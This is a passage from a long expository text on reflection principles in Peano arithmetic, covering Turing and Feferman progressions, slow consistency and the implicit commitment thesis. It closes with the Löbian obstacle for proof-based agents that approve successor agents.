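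by starting from φ(0) and applying the second condition n times. These proofs follow a single pattern, so EA can verify that there is one for every n. Uniform reflection then gives the displayed sentence for all n at once, and this is the induction axiom for φ.

Induction is the usual way to get from separate numerical cases to a general law. Kreisel and Lévy proved that induction is equivalent to the principle that if EA proves every instance of a general statement, the general statement is true. Someone who accepts EA but doubts induction for complex formulas must therefore doubt, for some formula, that EA's theorems are true.

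Local reflection would not be enough to give all of PA. By the argument given above for PA, local reflection for EA follows from EA and the true Π1 sentences. The axioms of EA and these sentences have bounded complexity, so by Rabin's theorem they do not imply all of PA.

The theorem also gives a second way to show that PA proves its finite parts consistent. Let T be any extension of PA in the same language, and let A be the conjunction of finitely many of its axioms. T proves that if EA + A proves φ(k), then EA proves A → φ(k). T contains uniform reflection for EA, so it can conclude that A → φ(k) holds. T also proves A, so φ(k) follows. This shows that T proves uniform reflection for EA + A. Trust in any finite part of PA or its extensions therefore comes from trust in EA and acceptance of the axioms in that part.

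Daniel Leivant and Lev Beklemishev matched the layers of PA with levels of reflection. For each n ≥ 1, IΣn is equivalent to EA together with uniform reflection for EA restricted to Σn+1 formulas. Leivant proved this for n ≥ 2 over PRA, and Beklemishev extended the result to n = 1 by using the weaker base theory EA. The derivation of induction partly explains the index n + 1. If φ is Σn, the displayed conditional is equivalent to a Σn+1 formula, so reflection at that level is enough.

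Reflection at a fixed level is also a kind of consistency. As with ¬Tr(x) earlier, uniform reflection for Σn+1 formulas is equivalent to saying that EA refutes no true Πn+1 sentence. Cordón–Franco and colleagues describe IΣn as EA plus the consistency of EA with all true Πn+1 sentences. PA is EA plus these consistency statements for every n.

The equivalence between induction and reflection depends on the language. Beklemishev and Pakhomov consider a theory that adds to EA a truth predicate T and the axiom ∀x(φ(x) ↔ T(φ(x))) for each arithmetical formula φ. Adding induction for all formulas containing T yields no arithmetical theorems beyond those of PA, but adding uniform reflection for this theory does. For any two particular sentences, the theory proves that their conjunction is true if and only if both are true. Reflection turns these separate theorems into one law about all sentences,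 with similar laws for "not" and the quantifiers. These laws and a further use of reflection imply uniform reflection for PA, and therefore Con(PA).

### Reflection repeated into the transfinite

Adding uniform reflection for PA to PA gives a new theory, which by Löb's theorem does not prove reflection for itself. One can add reflection for the new theory, and then for the next. In 1939 Turing studied what happens if this process continues past every finite stage.

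The stages are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, ..., ω·2, and much later ω², ω³ and ω^ω. T₀ is PA, and each T_{α+1} consists of T_α and reflection for T_α. At a later stage with no immediate predecessor, such as ω, the theory is the union of all the earlier theories.

Stating reflection for T_ω requires a formula that describes its axioms, and writing that formula requires a computable presentation of the stages up to ω. An ordinal like ω has many such presentations. As with Feferman's Con*, PA may be unable to prove that two of them are equivalent, so T_{ω+1} depends on which one is chosen.

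Turing used this freedom to show that for every true Π1 sentence there is a presentation of ω + 1 for which T_{ω+1} proves the sentence. The argument works even if each step adds only a consistency sentence. Let G be Goldbach's conjecture. We describe T_ω by a procedure that lists the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂, ... while checking the even numbers in turn. If it finds a counterexample to G, it also lists the axioms of T_{ω+1}. The procedure refers to a theory that it helps to define, which the diagonal construction makes possible. If G is true, the procedure lists exactly the axioms that T_ω should have.

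Now consider the theory T_{ω+1} + ¬G:

1. It proves Con(T_ω), which is an axiom of T_{ω+1}.
2. It proves that T_ω contains T_{ω+1}, because under ¬G the procedure finds a counterexample and adds those axioms.
3. It proves that T_ω proves ¬G, because checking the counterexample is a calculation.
4. It therefore proves Con(T_{ω+1} + ¬G), which is its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so T_{ω+1} proves G.

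Nobody can settle Goldbach's conjecture in this way. If G were false, T_ω would contain the statement of its own consistency, and T_{ω+1} would prove G only because it was inconsistent. We can know that this T_{ω+1} is trustworthy only if we already know that G is true.

Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every true sentence of arithmetic, given a suitable presentation. Feferman refuted this in 1962. Each axiom of local reflection for a sound theory is either provable in that theory or follows from a true Π1 sentence. So as long as every stage is sound, repeated local reflection proves only what already follows from PA plus the true Π1 sentences, and some axioms of uniform reflection for PA do not follow from these.

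Feferman's completeness theorem is that repeated uniform reflection does reach every true arithmetical sentence. His proof simulates the ω-rule, which infers ∀xφ(x) from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Every true arithmetical sentence has a proof using this rule whose infinite tree of steps a computer can generate. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains how Feferman showed that uniform reflection along a carefully chosen presentation can replace each use of the rule.

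Few logicians know the details of Feferman's original proof, which is technically difficult. Pakhomov and colleagues give a much shorter one in three steps:

1. For each sentence φ, there is a computable linear ordering L such that ACA0 proves that φ is true if and only if L is well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty set of its elements has a least one. If φ is false, some infinite series of witnesses shows this. The finite attempts to build such a series form a tree, and L arranges the tree in a line. An attempt that goes on forever becomes an endless descent in L.
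2. ACA0 plus the statement that L is well-ordered proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA plus induction along L. The proof adds definable sets to a model, as in the comparison of PA with ACA0.
3. Uniform reflection repeated along L, with one further stage at the top, proves induction along L.

If φ is true, L really is well-ordered, and the three steps together give a proof of φ from repeated reflection.

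The third step uses Löb's theorem to prove, in PA, the statement θ that the theory at each stage a proves induction up to every earlier stage b. By the theorem, it is enough to derive θ in PA from the assumption that PA proves θ. Under that assumption, PA also proves that the theory at stage b proves induction up to every c below b. The theory at stage a has reflection for the theory at stage b, so it proves induction up to every such c, and hence up to b.

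Feferman's proof gave ω^(ω^(ω+1)) as an upper bound on the number of stages. Pakhomov and colleagues found that ω^n + 1 stages are enough to prove any true Π2n+1 sentence. The twin prime conjecture is Π2, and so also Π3, which means that if it is true, some ordering of type ω + 1 yields a proof of it. They also showed that, for some true Π2n sentence, no ordering of type ω^n or less yields a proof. These bounds hold when any computable ordering that PA can prove to be linear is allowed. Turing and Feferman used notations devised by Stephen Kleene, which carry extra information, such as which stages have an immediate predecessor. With those notations, the stages below ω^ω are enough to prove every true sentence, and no smaller bound is enough.

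Feferman stressed that the theorem has limited significance for what anyone can know. Repeating uniform reflection along certain paths through Kleene's notations proves every arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths. Feferman's theorem also shows that the length of the shortest repetition of reflection that proves a sentence doesn't measure the sentence's strength, because an artificial presentation can have the answer built into it.

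With natural presentations, the number of repetitions does measure strength. Ulf Schmerl and Beklemishev showed that repeating the consistency statement ε0 times over EA, with the usual notation for the ordinals below ε0, implies Con(PA). Gentzen needed the same ordinal for his consistency proof.

### Slow consistency

PA + Con(PA) is the first step beyond PA in Turing's progressions of consistency sentences. Self-referential sentences like Rosser's yield theories between the two, but they are artificial. In *Slow Consistency*, Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann gave a natural intermediate theory using their slow consistency sentence, which does not depend on this kind of self-reference.

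The fast-growing function in this sentence belongs to a hierarchy indexed by ordinals:

- F₀(n) = n + 1.
- F_{α+1}(n) is the result of applying F_α to n, n + 1 times in succession.
- If α has no immediate predecessor, F_α(n) = F_{α[n]}(n), where α[0], α[1], α[2], ... is a fixed sequence of smaller ordinals that approaches α.

So F₁(n) = 2n + 1 and F₂(n) = 2^(n+1) × (n + 1) − 1. F₃(1) is 2047, and F₃(2) has more than 121 million digits. At ω the sequence is 0, 1, 2, ..., so F_ω(n) = F_n(n), and F_ω eventually overtakes every F_k with finite k. The sequence for ε0 is ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. F_ε0(0) is 1 and F_ε0(1) is 3, but F_ε0(2) is too large to write in any ordinary notation.

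A computer with unlimited time and memory could calculate F_ε0(n) for any n, but PA does not prove that F_ε0 has a value for every n. The slow consistency sentence, Con_s, is:

for every n, if F_ε0(n) has a value, then IΣn is consistent.

Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, describe Con_s as the ordinary consistency sentence for an unusual listing of PA's axioms, in which induction for Σn formulas appears only at step F_ε0(n). The list is complete because F_ε0 has a value for every n, but PA cannot rule out that the list stops growing.

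Con(PA) implies Con_s, but PA does not prove Con_s if PA is consistent. If it did, IΣk would also prove Con_s for some large k. IΣk proves the true Σ1 sentence that F_ε0(k) has a value, so it would then prove Con(IΣk), which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

To show that PA + Con_s does not prove Con(PA), Friedman and colleagues look for a model in which the first inconsistent layer of PA comes just where F_ε0 stops having values. Start with a nonstandard model M of PA in which F_ε0 has a value everywhere. Let a be a nonstandard number in M, and let e be F_ε0(a). A theorem of Robert Solovay supplies a second model N that agrees with M up to e. In N, IΣa is consistent, but some number below 2^(2^e) codes a proof of 0=1 from IΣa+1. There are then two cases:

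- F_ε0(a + 1) has no value in N. Then F_ε0 has no value at any larger number either, so every layer that Con_s vouches for is consistent in N. Con_s is true and Con(PA) is false.
- F_ε0(a + 1) has a value c in N. This c is so much larger than e that N can be cut off between the two. For any ordinary n, one can choose the cut so that the numbers below it satisfy induction for Πn+1 formulas and include the code of the proof of 0=1. They don't include c, so in the shortened structure F_ε0(a + 1) has no value, and again Con_s is true and Con(PA) is false.

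Either way, no finite part of PA, together with Con_s and ¬Con(PA), leads to a contradiction, so PA + Con_s does not prove Con(PA).

Whether PA can prove a slow consistency statement depends on what the slow function restricts. If it limits the size of the proofs instead of the axioms, the statement becomes "if F_ε0(n) has a value, then no number below n codes a proof of 0=1 in PA". PA proves this, because the value of F_ε0(n) bounds the number of steps that the descent in Gentzen's consistency proof can take.

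The same function yields a sentence that PA cannot decide, even up to interpretation: "there is a least number at which F_ε0 has no value, and that number is even". The sentence is false, because F_ε0 has a value at every number. But PA proves that each finite part of PA is consistent with the sentence and also with its negation. By Orey's theorem, PA therefore interprets both PA plus the sentence and PA plus its negation.

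Slow consistency can be repeated like ordinary consistency, and the number of repetitions needed to reach Con(PA) measures how far Con_s falls short of it. Freund and Pakhomov prove that ε0 repetitions of slow consistency are equivalent to Con(PA). *Slow Reflection* (2016) and *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* had already proved this independently of each other, using nonstandard models. One direction follows from the result of Schmerl and Beklemishev. Slow consistency implies the consistency of EA, so ε0 repetitions of slow consistency imply ε0 repetitions of consistency over EA, which imply Con(PA).

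Freund and Pakhomov's proof analyses derivations directly and uses no nonstandard models. The main step is to show in IΣ1 that if F_ε0(n) has a value, no proof with at most n symbols derives a contradiction from PA + Con_s. They conclude that PA can prove "PA + Con_s has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols" by proofs whose length is polynomial in n, whereas proofs that checked every candidate would be exponentially long. Pavel Pudlák conjectured that no such short proofs exist for PA + Con(PA). A proof of his conjecture would show that P ≠ NP and so settle the best-known open problem about the limits of efficient computation.

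The figure of ε0 depends on the exact definition of slow consistency. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* also studies a version with a small shift in the index, which asserts that if F_ε0 has a value at n, then a slightly higher layer than IΣn is consistent. That version reaches Con(PA) after ω repetitions. A third version, which its inventors compare to a square root, is strictly weaker than Con(PA) but reaches it after only two repetitions.

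## Whether accepting a theory commits you to its soundness (1991 onward)

Neither Con(PA) nor uniform reflection for PA follows from the axioms of PA, but many logicians think anyone who accepts the axioms must accept both. In *Reflecting on Incompleteness* (1991), Feferman used reflection principles to generate larger and larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis in a 2015 paper that criticised it. In his formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in the same language that are independent of those axioms.

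Holders of the thesis claim that someone who accepts PA and refuses Con(PA) is making a mistake, not that people who accept PA will come to believe Con(PA). Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, takes "accepting" a theory to mean using it, as opposed to merely studying it. Algebraists, for example, study what follows from the group axioms without asserting those axioms outright, so the question of whether group theory is sound does not arise for them.

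### The argument from incoherence

Suppose someone asserts the theorems of PA one after another and then adds, "but perhaps not everything I prove this way is true." She seems to take back what she has just asserted. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) quotes Halbach's earlier remark that accepting a theory without believing it consistent strikes many logicians as "at least as odd if not incoherent".

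The usual argument for this impression appeals to truth. The axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs every theorem is true. PA has no truth predicate for all its sentences, but one can add a new predicate T, axioms for how truth behaves with "not", "and" and "for every", and induction for formulas containing T. The enlarged theory proves that every theorem of PA is true. Brauer doubts that this supports the thesis, because the reflection principles now follow from PA together with a theory of truth, and nothing shows that the theory of truth was implicit in accepting PA.

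Brauer's own argument uses certainty instead. A person is mathematically certain of a sentence if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist don't count. The argument has two premises:

- It is certain that if the axioms of S hold and φ is provable from them, then φ holds.
- If ψ → θ is certain and ψ is certain, then θ is certain.

So if the axioms of S are certain, then Pr_S(φ) → φ is certain for every sentence φ. The person must recognise the axioms under the description that Pr_S uses. This requirement excludes artificial descriptions like Feferman's Ax*. She doesn't have to go through the argument herself, because it concerns only how her reasons for belief and doubt are related.

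For a theory with finitely many axioms, joined into one sentence A, PA proves the conditional in the first premise, A → (Pr_A(φ) → φ). The same result makes PA reflexive. PA as a whole has no such theorem, because no consistent sentence of arithmetic implies all of PA's axioms, so no sentence can take the place of A. Brauer treats the premise as obvious in general. Most people would agree, but for PA they would be relying on an idea of all the axioms holding at once, which comes close to the notion of truth that the argument was meant to avoid.

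The argument also applies only to theories that are certain. If "certain" were replaced with "justifiably believed", the argument would imply that nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory, since they would then be justified in believing 0=1. Brauer accepts that ordinary justification is not strong enough to rule this out. The argument therefore has no consequences for someone who finds PA very plausible but not certain.

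### A mathematician who has used only Σ5 induction

A mathematician might accept PA but so far have used induction only for formulas up to Σ5. Someone could ask whether she trusts her next proof.

If she intends to stay within Σ5 induction, PA gives her an answer, since it proves uniform reflection for IΣ5. She does not need all of PA. IΣ6 proves the axioms of IΣ5 and is equivalent to EA plus uniform reflection for Σ7 formulas, so it proves that every theorem of IΣ5 up to Σ7 is true. But to use this result she must rely on Σ6 induction, which she has never used, and justifying IΣ6 in the same way takes Σ7 induction.

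Suppose someone reasoning in PA may use any of its axioms in her next proof. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot show in advance that if she proves φ, then φ is true, unless PA already proves φ. Once she has written the proof down, it uses induction only up to some Σn, and PA can show that if φ is provable with that much induction, then φ is true. She has also now derived φ itself.

What PA leaves unendorsed therefore matters only for proofs she has not seen. Suppose a reliable colleague tells her that PA proves the twin prime conjecture, but he has lost the proof. If he remembers that it used nothing beyond Σ40 induction, she can derive the conjecture in PA from his report. If he remembers only that it was a proof in PA, she needs a reflection axiom that PA may not prove. (An artificial agent that must approve a successor's conclusions before seeing them has the same problem.)

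She could try to avoid the problem by trusting only proofs up to Σ1000. She would probably never notice the restriction, and PA would prove reflection for the proofs it allowed. But her reason for accepting Σ1000 induction is equally a reason for accepting Σ1001 induction, so the limit is arbitrary. This is a good reason, though not a purely logical one, to think that her trust extends to all of PA. PA + ¬Con(PA) also proves reflection for each of its finite parts, yet it refutes its own consistency. Proving reflection for every finite part is therefore compatible with rejecting the whole, so defenders of the thesis have to appeal to her reasons for accepting the axioms.

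### Finitism and Isaacson's thesis

Dean objects that some people have good reasons to accept a theory and nothing beyond it. He calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory's axioms don't imply.

His first example is finitism as William Tait analysed it in 1981. Tait's finitist understands numbers as finite sequences and accepts the functions built by repeating operations she already has. Tait argued that she can prove exactly the theorems of PRA. Even induction for Σ2 formulas is too much for her, because it yields the Ackermann function, which PRA cannot define. Yet adding uniform reflection for PRA to PRA gives all of PA. If accepting PRA committed the finitist to uniform reflection, it would also commit her to induction axioms she has reasons to refuse.

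*The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) adds a more extreme case. Edward Nelson doubted even that powers of numbers always exist. Samuel Buss's weak theory S¹₂ is compatible with this doubt, but adding uniform reflection for pure logic, the principle that whatever logic alone proves holds, makes it at least as strong as PA. The usual derivation of induction for a formula φ from reflection needs a proof of n steps for each number n, and S¹₂ cannot show that such long proofs always exist. A technique of Robert Solovay's avoids this problem by replacing φ with a related formula that has much shorter proofs, and reflection then yields induction for φ. So someone who shares Nelson's doubts cannot accept this reflection principle without giving them up.

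Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's thesis that PA is complete for purely arithmetical truth. Isaacson counts a truth as arithmetical if we can perceive it directly from our grasp of the structure of the natural numbers, or from other truths of this kind. The Gödel sentence of PA does not qualify, although it is true and mentions only numbers. To see that it is true, we have to understand that it expresses its own unprovability in PA and see that PA is consistent. Isaacson calls notions such as unprovability and consistency hidden higher-order concepts. Uniform reflection for PA also goes beyond arithmetic in his sense, and over PA it is equivalent to induction along Gentzen's ordering ε0 for every formula of arithmetic.

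On Isaacson's position, the mathematician's grasp of the numbers in the Σ5 case supports each certificate for IΣ5, IΣ6 and so on, because these are theorems of PA, but it does not support trusting a proof from an unspecified layer. She may still trust such a proof, but for reasons beyond those she has for accepting PA. Tait's finitist would have objected to her work well before she reached Σ5.

In response to the finitist example, Brauer points out that the thesis applies only to someone who accepts a theory under a description. The finitist can accept each axiom of PRA as she meets it. To accept PRA as a whole, she would have to recognise that every definition by primitive recursion is legitimate. Tait himself says she cannot formulate this, because she lacks the general notion of a function. The reply protects the thesis, but it also implies that a reasoner can coherently trust every part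 of a theory while having no view about the whole.

Brauer explicitly concedes to Isaacson that a clever animal might grasp the axioms of PA and reason from them without any general concept of proof, and that it would then have no commitment to reflection. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have the concept, as humans do or can. Isaacson would not obviously disagree, because he allows that we can know Con(PA) but denies that this knowledge comes from our understanding of the numbers alone.

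### Truth without new theorems

Nicolai and Piazza try to save the thesis from Dean's examples by separating what everyone who accepts a theory S must accept from what depends on her reasons. The common part, which they call the semantic core, consists of S and two additions about a truth predicate T:

- axioms stating that truth behaves as expected with the logical words, for instance that "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true
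- the single sentence "all non-logical axioms of S are true"

The semantic core does not include induction for formulas containing T. Graham Leigh proved that if S contains EA, the core proves no sentences in the language of S that S does not already prove. So someone who holds that PA exhausts arithmetical truth can accept the core of PA without contradicting herself. Feferman's reasoner accepts the same core and also allows T into the induction schema, which gives a far stronger theory. Nicolai and Piazza think their result probably extends to theories as weak as Nelson's, but this remains a conjecture.

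The core proves that all the axioms of PA are true and that modus ponens preserves truth, but it does not prove soundness, which says that all the theorems of PA are true. That proof would need induction over the lines of a proof for the property "this line is true". PA has the corresponding induction axiom for each partial truth definition Tr_n, but not for the truth predicate T, because T is not a formula of arithmetic.

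In the Σ5 case, the mathematician can assert in one sentence that every induction axiom of PA is true, including those she has never used. She can go through any finished proof line by line and conclude that its last line is true, but she has no general assurance that every proof ends in a true line. Anyone moved by the argument from incoherence will find this an odd place to stop, since she accepts that the axioms are true and that the rule preserves truth, but not that the theorems are true. Nicolai and Piazza reply that induction for T is a mathematical principle about numbers, not part of the meaning of truth, and so needs its own justification. This may not be much of an obstacle for someone who accepts PA, since her reason for accepting induction for every arithmetical formula was presumably not that the formulas were arithmetical.

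### Entitlement and believability

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, argues that reflecting on a theory one accepts can lead to warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief. He treats working in a theory as a project that presupposes the reflection principle. Someone reasonably engaged in a project is entitled to its presuppositions by default, much as people may rely on their eyesight without first proving it reliable. On this view, the Σ5 mathematician may trust her next proof, whatever induction it uses, as long as she has no reason to doubt PA. But the only evidence she can offer for this trust is that her work presupposes it.

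This covers theories that are less than certain, where Brauer's argument fails, and gives a weaker conclusion about them. Halbach objects that we should not presuppose soundness. Logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logical systems, and he would not accept Horsten's reasoning in an exam in place of a proof by induction. The objection is convincing for a newly invented system but less so for PA, because generations of mathematicians have used its axioms and its soundness proof is well known. However, anyone who relies on that proof is no longer relying on entitlement.

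Cezary Cieśliński proposed in 2017 to reason about which sentences are believable instead of which are true. One of his principles is that if every numerical case of a formula is believable, then so is the general statement. PA proves every numerical case of "if y codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)", so by the principle the uniform reflection axiom for φ is believable. The formal theory proves only that the axiom is believable, and the reasoner must still go on to believe it. The result gives the Σ5 mathematician a reason to trust her next proof if she accepts the principle. *Reflecting on believability* studies the theory further and leaves open whether one must accept a commitment or only may accept it.

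A commitment may also depend on how someone accepts a theory. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that someone who treats a theory merely as a useful instrument still takes on some commitments, though weaker ones than someone who accepts it as a foundation.

### Two axioms for commitment

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, ask which general assumptions about commitment are enough to yield uniform reflection. They find that two will do:

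- Invariance: if a weak background theory proves that a fast, mechanical procedure turns every proof in S into a proof of the same sentence in S′, then whatever S commits one to, S′ does too.
- Reflection: if the background theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of S, then accepting S commits one to ∀xφ(x).

Each assumption is harmless by itself. The first, invariance, holds if accepting a theory commits one to nothing beyond the theory. The second supplies general statements, but these add no new theorems to S if S contains EA and S's axioms come from schemas like induction.

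Together, the two assumptions are much stronger. Take any formula φ(x), and let S′ be S plus, for each pair of numbers x and y, the axiom "if y codes a proof in S of φ(x), then φ(x)". S already proves all these axioms by short, uniform proofs, so proofs in S′ can be converted into proofs in S. By the second assumption, accepting S′ commits one to the general statement about all x and y, uniform reflection for φ. By invariance, accepting S does too. The two assumptions require no further commitments, because both hold if one's commitments are exactly the consequences of S and uniform reflection for S.

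Suppose that the Σ5 mathematician accepts only the induction she has used, so that her theory is IΣ5. Uniform reflection for IΣ5 implies uniform reflection for EA, and therefore all of PA. PA also proves uniform reflection for IΣ5. So the two assumptions commit her to exactly PA, including Σ6 induction and every higher layer. She reaches Con(PA) only by applying them again to PA. Brauer's version of the thesis concerns local reflection, which for IΣ5, as for EA, is too weak to imply all of PA's induction. On that version, she would be committed to trusting any further proof from Σ5 induction, but not to every new induction axiom.

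Someone who rejects uniform reflection must reject one of the two assumptions. The second is hard to reject, because it passes from the individual cases to the general statement only where all the cases are already axioms. Invariance seems more doubtful. The extra axioms of S′ are on its list only because someone chose φ and put them there, whereas people accept PA because they find its basic axioms and the induction schema evident. Brauer therefore insists that commitment depends on the description under which one accepts a theory. If that is right, two theories with the same theorems may carry different commitments.

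### Halbach's overthinking objection

In a talk in March 2026, Halbach raised a new objection, the overthinking objection, that accepting a reasonable theory may implicitly commit a person to a contradiction. PA + ¬Con(PA) is an easy example, since it refutes its own consistency. Dean had excluded it by limiting the thesis to ω-consistent theories. Halbach rejects such limits because a person must be able to tell whether her theory satisfies them. But he agrees that PA + ¬Con(PA) is not a reasonable theory, so the objection needs better examples.

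One of his candidates adds to PA a truth predicate that applies even to sentences about truth. The theory has axioms for "not", "and" and "for every", along with full induction. It proves no new arithmetical sentences and is a natural choice for proving that logic is sound. One can then add the statement that all its theorems are true, then the same statement for the enlarged theory, and so on. After any finite number of steps, the theory still proves only true sentences of arithmetic. But the union of these theories is ω-inconsistent, and adding the statement that all theorems of the union are true produces a contradiction.

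Another candidate is a theory with infinitely many truth predicates T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each applies only to sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers. All its arithmetical theorems are true, but adding uniform reflection just once makes it inconsistent.

The examples count against the thesis in its most general form, but not against reflection on PA itself. If PA is sound, uniform reflection for PA is true, and so are its iterations along genuine well-orderings. Defenders of the thesis can call both theories unreasonable, but then, as Halbach says, they have to explain what makes a theory unreasonable. He also thinks that judging the objection requires more examples and a more precise version of the thesis.

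Halbach himself suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". In his view, people who accept PA quickly also accept a theory of truth for it, or assume that its axioms are true in some structure. They then piece together an informal soundness proof, forget what they added, and take the conclusion to have been implicit in PA all along. If he is right, the Σ5 mathematician may well be correct to trust a proof from any layer of PA, but her trust rests on a belief about truth that she holds in addition to the axioms.

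## Agents that must trust their successors (2013 onward)

A mathematician who hears that PA proves the twin prime conjecture can ask to see the proof, but an agent that builds its own replacement cannot inspect the replacement's reasoning, because it has not happened yet. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses one design for such an agent, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003. This program can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is worth making.

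In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor of the same design. Their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, compares successive agents of this kind to tiles that repeat across a plane. The agent is part of the world it acts on, so building a successor is an action like any other. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, explains that such an agent has to treat itself as one more physical system whose parts can change.

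### The Löbian obstacle

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an agent reasons in a theory T that contains PA. The agent performs an act only after proving in T that the act meets its goal. (The original model also permits acts that change nothing of importance.) One possible act is to build a successor with the same theory and the same rule.

Suppose the successor will control a pump with settings from 0 to 9, and the goal is to never let the pressure exceed a limit. Let Safe(b) be the sentence "setting b keeps the pressure within the limit".

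1. The parent can read the successor's program, so T proves "for every b, if the successor chooses b, then Pr_T(Safe(b))".
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs T to prove "for every b, if the successor chooses b, then Safe(b)".
3. The natural way from the first statement to the second is Pr_T(Safe(b)) → Safe(b), for each b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if it already proves Safe(b).

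If the parent has proved every setting safe, it does not need the successor's judgment. If some setting is dangerous, the parent cannot prove them all safe. Suppose T refutes Safe(9). Then Pr_T(Safe(9)) → Safe(9) is equivalent in T to ¬Pr_T(Safe(9)), and so to Con(T). The parent has proved that setting 9 is dangerous and that the successor would choose it only with a proof that it is safe, but the parent still cannot rule out that the successor will find such a proof.

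The parent could avoid step 3 by simulating the successor to learn which setting it will choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this under what they call the Vingean principle, because a successor whose every choice the parent can predict is no cleverer than the parent. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong reference page, defines the Löbian obstacle as the resulting inability to prove that later agents' conclusions will be true.

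*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the same obstacle for the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Those logics assume that an agent knows the truths of logic, knows what follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows. With "knows" in place of "proves", these are the derivability conditions D1 to D3. The logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Once the language contains self-referential sentences, Löb's proof shows that the agent knows everything, including 0=1. The logics of belief do not assume that beliefs are true, but they imply that the agent believes its beliefs are true, which is enough for a contradiction. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

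### Descending through the layers of PA

Reflexivity lets the parent avoid the obstacle in a limited case. A parent that uses all of PA can approve a successor that uses only a finite part F of PA, without examining any setting. This is because PA proves uniform reflection for F, and so proves "for every b, if F proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)". The parent cannot approve a successor that uses all of PA in this way. Both conclusions follow from applying the theorems on reflection to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model.

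If a computer can simulate the pump, Safe(b) is a Π1 sentence, so it is true if the successor proves it in a consistent theory. By the same theorems, an agent using IΣ5 proves Con(IΣ4) and can approve a successor using IΣ4. That approval covers everything the successor proves, including its reasons for building its own successor with IΣ3. The line continues through IΣ2 and IΣ1 to EA, where it ends after six agents because EA cannot prove even Robinson arithmetic consistent.

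Each agent in the line can also prove less than its parent. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new copies of part of itself after each cut. Every strategy eventually wins. For each height, PA proves that every strategy beats hydras of that height, but it does not prove the single statement that this holds for all heights. Each layer IΣn proves it only for heights up to some limit, which falls as n does. A late agent may therefore be unable to justify moves that its ancestors could have justified easily.

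An agent using PA must choose some IΣn for its first successor. It can make n as large as it likes, but that choice fixes the number of generations that can follow. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a similar descent through a progression like Turing's, in which an agent using T + (n + 1) can trust a successor using T + n. An agent using the union of all these theories, T + ω, must pick some T + n for its successor. Starting at a larger ordinal still allows only finitely many successors, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

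A reader of their paper suggested a simpler rule, under which each agent acts only on proofs in a fixed theory and builds only agents with the same restrictions. If the fixed theory is a finite part F of PA, a parent using PA can approve all its descendants. It proves by induction on the number of generations that every descendant acts only on proofs in F, and that whatever F proves about the pump is true. But no descendant may adopt a better theory than F, and each one copies itself because the rule permits it, without any reason of its own to think the copy is safe. The reader himself asked whether these drawbacks were too great.

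### A number that counts down

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two ways to let the line go on without a fixed end. In one of them, which they call parametric polymorphism, all the agents use the same theory. It adds to T a name κ for a natural number that the axioms do not specify, and the schema

κ > 0 → (Pr_κ(φ) → φ⁻).

Here Pr_κ means provability in the enlarged theory, and φ⁻ is the sentence φ with κ − 1 in place of κ.

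Suppose the goal is that nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps. The successor acts only when it has proved this for the κ steps starting with its own. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can use the schema to conclude that κ − 1 steps are safe, starting with the successor's first. The parent has checked its own step separately, so all κ steps are safe. This satisfies the parent's rule, so the parent can build a successor with the same theory.

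If T is sound, κ can be any number, by induction. When κ is 0, the schema is true because its condition is false. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then all the theorems are also true when κ is n, so the schema is true when κ is n + 1. A proof that nothing goes wrong for κ steps therefore guarantees safety for every number of steps.

The agents cannot draw that last conclusion themselves. If their theory proved κ > 0, it would also prove that its own proofs are sound for every sentence that doesn't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. So their trust weakens with each successor when they pass on ordinary mathematics. If a successor proves the twin prime conjecture, its parent may conclude only that the conjecture is true if κ > 0. If the successor relied on a proof by its own successor, the condition becomes κ > 1. The method was meant as a technical result,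 and it is hard to say what κ would mean to a real agent.

### Sequences of theories without an end

The other method gives each agent a different theory, so that the agent using T₀ trusts T₁, the agent using T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever. The most direct attempt, in which each T_n consists of PA and the axiom Con(T_{n+1}), fails. Let θ be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent".

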